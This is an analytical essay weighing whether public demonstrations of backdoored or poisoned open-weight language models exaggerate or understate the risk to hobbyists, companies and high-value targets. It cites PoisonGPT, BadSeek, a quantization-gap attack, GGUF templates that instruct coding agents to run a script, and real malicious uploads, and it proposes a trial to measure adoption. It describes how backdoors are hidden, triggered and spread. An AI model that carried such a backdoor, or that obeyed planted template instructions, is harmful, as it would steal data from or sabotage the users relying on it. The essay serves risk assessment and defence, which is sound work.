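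Hugging Face can remove models quickly once somebody complains. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that JFrog exposed in November, in which an AI agent uploaded models containing a program that stole login credentials. Hugging Face had shown no warning for one of the models, yet it disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog could point to a malicious program in the files, whereas someone who suspected a backdoor in a model's weights would usually have much less evidence to show.

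A model can pass a benchmark and still have a backdoor. PoisonGPT, for example, scored almost the same as the original model on a hate-speech test. Benchmarks sometimes help, because a clumsy attacker can damage a model's general ability, as happened to the largest coding agent that Zhan and colleagues hardened.

BadSeek shows that a model can be dangerous even when it runs on the user's own machine. In *Show HN*, the forum thread that announced the model, Shankar, posting as sshh12, reported seeing many people assume "if I can run it locally, nothing can go wrong". In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar separates three risks: the company hosting a model can misuse what its users type, the files can contain malware, and the weights can contain a backdoor. Running the model locally removes only the first. BadSeek can do damage even if the computer has no internet connection, because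 the script it adds to a web page runs later, in the browsers of people who visit the page.

### The case that they exaggerate

Sceptics can argue that the demonstrations exaggerate the danger, partly from what the demonstrators have said. Huynh and Hardouin admitted that their lookalike name relied on a user's mistake, and Huynh, speaking to Vice, played down both the model's power and the consequences. Later models were hardly more likely to attract users. BadSeek had a warning in its name, and Chaos Labs used a model with 0.6 billion weights. The line that Mada's models added to the Linux kernel only printed "Hacked" in a log. On this view, demonstrators warn of threats to democracy on the basis of minor faults in models that few people want and would find only by mistyping a name.

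The complaint about trivial payloads is the weakest of these. Demonstrators choose harmless payloads for good reasons, and an attacker who can add a line that prints "Hacked" can probably add a worse one. The complaint about weak models has some force, but the template attack worked on 18 models and Mada's on five, so backdoors are clearly not limited to models nobody would use. The complaint about the typing error is much stronger. A demonstration that needs a mistake to reach anyone is little evidence of danger to people who don't make it, and most people copy addresses correctly.

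Some programmers also think the attention to backdoored models is misplaced. In the thread that sshh12 started, one commenter called the risk from third-party software packages "far, far greater". The commenter argued that a programmer at least has to look at a model's code before pasting it in, whereas hardly anyone reads a whole package. Another thought the immediate harm from backdoored models was small because nobody really trusted models' output yet, but expected the danger to grow as people relied on them more.

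The comparison with packages is almost certainly right so far. Experimental packages ran on thousands of strangers' computers, while weight backdoors have no publicly confirmed victim. But the smaller risk can still deserve attention, and the two can combine. For example, the one-letter error in a package name that Shankar suggested would send the programmer to an attacker's package. Models have already made similar mistakes by accident. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado asked four models programming questions in early 2024, and all four recommended packages that did not exist, at rates from 22% to 65%. Those models are now old, but a backdoor could produce the same mistake on purpose, always with a name the attacker had registered.

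The argument that programmers read a model's code before using it has become less convincing. Even in that February 2025 thread, one participant pointed out that a programmer's tools may run tests on new code before the programmer has read it. Shankar replied that the coding tool Cursor had a mode that writes code and runs commands by itself, and that this mode was becoming very popular.

### The case that they understate

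The demonstrators made little effort to find victims. Mithril put a warning on PoisonGPT's page, Shankar announced BadSeek publicly, and Fogel and colleagues took their models down afterwards, partly to minimise harm. None of them faked popularity, got an established repackager to convert the model, or broke into a trusted account. The main demonstrations also used none of the other ways Arif and colleagues list for poisoned files to spread, including lightly edited copies of a project and recommendations inside a company.

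With a little more effort, real attackers have since drawn many more downloads than PoisonGPT did. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,488 for the most popular one, about 37 times PoisonGPT's total. Neither account name appears to imitate a famous one. The attackers offered uncensored models, which people usually have to get from a third party anyway.

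These 2,428 downloads don't show that 2,428 people were harmed. The title of Düzgün's post calls them "victims", but Düzgün notes in the text that downloads are not people. The files for Mir2k's two models contained a hidden Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. It was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November Mir2k changed the models' templates so that each answer would open with a command that unpacks and starts the program. Anyone who had downloaded a model earlier had the program but not the new template. The download count is from the following day, so most of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads presumably came before the change. Users who had the new template still had to run the command to start the program.

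The attacks are decent evidence that a stranger can attract downloads, but only weakly support claims about harm. They also used templates and a hidden program, so they don't show that anyone is altering weights. But they expose a gap in the demonstrations, which all tested a file that stayed the same. An attacker can upload something that looks harmless, wait for it to become popular, and change it later.

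Fogel and colleagues present their attack as a lower bound on impact. In one test, a poisoned web agent sent out the user's full payment details, and the researchers chose not to try anything worse. That description is fair for the harm to someone who has installed the model, but not for the overall danger, which also depends on how many people install it. If a real attacker did ten times as much damage to each victim, but only one user in 1,000 installed the model, the average harm across all users would be a hundredth of the harm demonstrated.

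Demonstrations could understate the danger most for attacks on a single target. In Shankar's scenario, an intelligence agency makes its backdoor respond only to particular system prompts, so ordinary users never see it. The agency waits for one adversary to adopt the model, perhaps in a military system cut off from the internet. A public demonstration has no particular victim and almost no budget, so it can provide little evidence about such attacks.

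Agents widen the gap because they may act by themselves, whereas a chat model's wrong answer needs a person to act on it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* concerns an agent whose weights make it smuggle data out through DNS lookups, the requests that computers send to find a website's address. But like most demonstrations, it relies on the victim downloading a popular-looking model from a public hub.

The two cases mostly concern different users, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company that uses official releases can learn almost nothing about its own risk from PoisonGPT's typing error, and a hobbyist looking for an uncensored model can learn even less.

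### A hobbyist with a new quantized copy

The demonstrations are about right on how easily an attacker could make a poisoned copy of a model and keep it online for a while. A hobbyist could find such a copy when a newly released model's official weights are too big for a laptop and they search Hugging Face for a smaller version.

PoisonGPT badly understates the chance that someone will find and choose a poisoned model. A hobbyist doesn't have to mistype anything to reach a malicious upload, because an unfamiliar account may be the only one offering the quantized version they want until an established repackager catches up. Quantized models have also become more popular, rising from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 in Longpre and colleagues' data.

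The hobbyist may also trust other people's tests of the original model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this. If quantization rounds every weight between 0.035 and 0.045 to 0.04, an attacker can move a weight from 0.044 to 0.036 without changing the quantized model. The attacker can use this slack to make the original behave well while the quantized copy stays malicious. GGUF's rounding is more complicated, but the researchers used the gaps between original and rounded weights to work out how much slack they had.

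"Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization" describes an attack in which a model behaves normally until it is quantized. The paper tests it on three language models and nine kinds of GGUF quantization. The gap between the original and quantized models was 88.7 percentage points in a test of insecure code, but only 30.1 points when the aim was to make the model refuse harmless requests. Because the original looks harmless, a demonstration that poisons the downloaded file directly understates the chance that a malicious model gets past a hobbyist who checks only the original's reputation.

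Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files, so a program could automatically warn users when a template matched neither the official one nor any common version. The warnings would include false alarms because some honest publishers change their templates.

The harm then depends on how the hobbyist uses the model. For someone who only chats with it, the agent demonstrations exaggerate the harm, because the model cannot read email or run programs. A hobbyist who connects it to a coding agent is much more exposed. According to ThreatRoundup, timdedid's templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Anyone using the agent for an afternoon would probably type that, so demonstrations with a rare trigger phrase also understate how likely a trigger is to occur.

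### A company that pins an official release

A more careful company copies the model's address from the publisher's website, so its staff can't reach a lookalike by mistyping the name. It also pins the release to one commit hash, so later changes to the repository don't affect it. Anyone who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would not have received the template that prints the command.

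For this company, the demonstrations greatly exaggerate how easy the hosting step is. Uploading to a new account is easy, but here the attacker has to poison the official release by stealing access to the publisher's account, recruiting an employee or getting poisoned data into the training. None of the main demonstrations tested how hard that is. An attacker who succeeds doesn't have to get the company to find or choose the model, since the company was going to use the release anyway.

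Pinning can also preserve a backdoor. If the release already had one when the company chose it, the company keeps the backdoor even after the publisher replaces the file, until someone tells the company to update.

The demonstrations are roughly right about how easily a backdoor passes checks, because a narrow trigger can get past a company's tests as easily as a researcher's. They may understate the chance of the trigger appearing at a company that handles a great many requests, since even a rare phrase eventually turns up. Their exaggeration of the hosting step probably far outweighs this understatement.

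A demonstration with one imaginary victim understates the danger a widely used release poses to society as a whole, even if it exaggerates the risk to each company, because one poisoned release can affect many companies at once. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* examined computers running the local-model program Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach, and found that the same three model families (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) were the most used by every measure. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a one in 100,000 chance of running a poisoned model in a given year. If their risks are independent, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one is affected, and probably only one. If they all use the same release, there is only a one in 100,000 chance that any are affected, but then all 10,000 are. The expected number of victims is 0.1 either way.

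### A company that uses a hosted service

Many companies never download weights and instead send text to a model on a provider's servers. If the provider trained the model itself and keeps the weights private, a poisoned upload on Hugging Face cannot replace it. The chance that a company finds and chooses the poisoned model by this route is practically zero, so the demonstrations exaggerate those two steps about as much as possible.

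A provider that hosts open models finds and chooses them for its customers. If it chooses a backdoored model, it could expose thousands of companies that have never heard of the repository the model came from. The risk is presumably small, since providers have staff to vet models and a reputation to protect, but no demonstration has measured it.

Customers of a hosted service also can't easily check the model for backdoors. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, which the provider usually doesn't share. A customer can test the model's answers, but the provider could change the model the next day. A commenter in Shankar's thread imagined an insider giving a tainted model to one organisation, or to users identified by their writing style. Hub demonstrations don't cover that danger because the attacker never uploads anything.

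A company that uses a hosted model may also switch to a downloaded one at short notice. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, when commercial services blocked its investigation of an attack, and it advised other defenders to vet a downloadable model before they need one.

### A high-value target

The exposure formula assumes that an attacker is trying to compromise the user's model. This overstates the threat to most users, since nobody is particularly interested in attacking their email filters. The assumption is reasonable for a defence ministry or the maintainers of the Linux kernel, and in those cases most of the demonstrations' shortcuts cause them to understate the danger.

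When building a backdoor, a well-funded attacker can study how the target works and match the trigger to it. A commenter under Shankar's post suggested a backdoor that operates only when a decision-maker uses the model in a theatre of war, and makes the model give advice that adds 5% to 10% to the logistics work. The extra work would be hard to notice even with a clean copy of the model for comparison. If the work per task has a standard deviation of 30% of the average, an investigator would need about 560 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase at the usual 5% significance level. The trigger would also have to be active during the comparison.

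The demonstrations are least realistic about how victims find and choose a model. Their makers uploaded a model and waited, while an attacker with one target can learn which model the target already uses and go after the publisher, the hub, a contractor or an employee. Repeated attempts also greatly improve the attacker's odds. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

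Such targets also have better defences than a hobbyist. They may test models for months, restrict what an agent can do, or keep it on a network with no outside connection. A demonstration in which an agent emails a file to a stranger exaggerates the harm in that setting. An isolated model can still sabotage the people who rely on it by writing flawed code or giving bad advice, but the demonstration provides little evidence about that risk.

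None of this makes an attack of Shankar's kind likely in any given year. An intelligence agency has other ways into a ministry, many of them better understood and quicker to produce results than a backdoor that waits for the right prompt. The demonstrations understate the damage such an attack could do, but they provide no evidence about whether any agency has chosen to mount one.

### A test that would measure adoption

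Nobody appears to have run a trial like the one in the 39% example, but earlier research supplies most of the parts.

The researchers could take a popular open model, make honest quantized copies, and train a harmless mark into each, such as answering one long nonsense question with a particular line of nonsense. Nobody would type the question by accident, so other users would get the usual answers. The mark is technically a weight backdoor, which makes it more realistic than a package that contacts a server. The researchers should first measure how often it survives further training. If it survives 70% of the time, they would divide the number of marked models they find by 0.7 to estimate how many were built from their copies.

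Each copy should have its own mark and its own route to users. One could appear under a lookalike name, another under a new account with an ordinary name, and another through an established repackager that had agreed to take part. The trial would then show how much the routes differ, which is impossible with a single upload.

The trial needs Hugging Face's cooperation, because only the hub can see how many people searched for the model and which copies they looked at. Without those figures, the trial's results would be as hard to interpret as PoisonGPT's 40 downloads. The hub could also count distinct accounts and contact their owners afterwards. Digregorio and colleagues got the company's permission to upload their test files, so cooperation seems possible.

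A control repository would help to remove automatic downloads. Lanyado used one after noticing that models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist under that name. Lanyado registered an empty package with the name, and a second one called "blabladsa123" to see how many downloads came from scanners:

genuine downloads ≈ downloads of the tempting name − downloads of the control

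Subtracting the downloads of a package with a gibberish name gives an estimate of more than 30,000 genuine downloads of "huggingface-cli" in three months. This assumes that scanners treat both packages alike, which is doubtful because a security company is probably more interested in a name containing "huggingface" than in gibberish. A better control for a model would have a plausible name, the same size and format, and random weights. Some people would download it by mistake, so subtracting their downloads would make the estimate slightly too low.

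Lanyado also searched GitHub and found the package in large companies' repositories. The instructions for an Alibaba research project included a step to install it. This is better evidence of adoption than the download count, because someone had chosen the package and instructed others to use it.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a fuller way to count use. They looked for flagged models in code, applications on Hugging Face and further-trained descendants, and also in projects that distribute software packages. They found 185 packages from 111 such repositories, mostly container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). Researchers could search the same places for the marked models, leaving out test files, which are weak evidence of real use.

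Searching public code misses private products, so the researchers should also look for running models. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 computers running Ollama that were reachable from the internet over 293 days. If a similar scan found no marked model, the 95% upper bound on the share of computers running one would be about one in 58,000. But 36% of the computers appeared only once, and many of those may have been experiments. Counting only the 13% that appeared more than 100 times would raise the bound to about one in 7,600. Neither figure would apply to companies that keep their models off the public internet, and people who leave a model open to strangers may be less careful than average in choosing one.

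How much a failure to find any adopters should reassure the reader depends heavily on how likely the researchers are to detect each one. Suppose 10,000 people look for the model and one in 1,000 puts a marked copy to real use, giving ten adopters. If the researchers have a 9% chance of detecting each adopter, they have about a 61% chance of finding at least one, close to the 60% in the earlier example. If they have a 30% chance of detecting each, their chance of missing all ten is 2.8%, and finding nothing would lower the reader's 5% to about 0.2% instead of 2.2%.

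Consent is the hardest part of the trial, because it works only if people don't know which models are marked, and some of them might build products on one. Tschacher ran his package experiment without asking anyone, while Birsan tested only organisations that had agreed. Companies could agree to a model trial in the same way, with their security departments knowing about it but not their developers. Those that volunteered would probably be more careful than most, so the result would understate adoption elsewhere.

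Hobbyists have no security department to consent to the study on their behalf. A notice on each marked model's page would be honest, but it would drive away some of the people the researchers want to study, as PoisonGPT's warning may have done. Hugging Face could instead tell all its users that some repositories belong to a study of how people choose models, without saying which. It could let users opt out and steer those who do away from the marked copies. When the trial ended, it could notify everyone else who had downloaded one.
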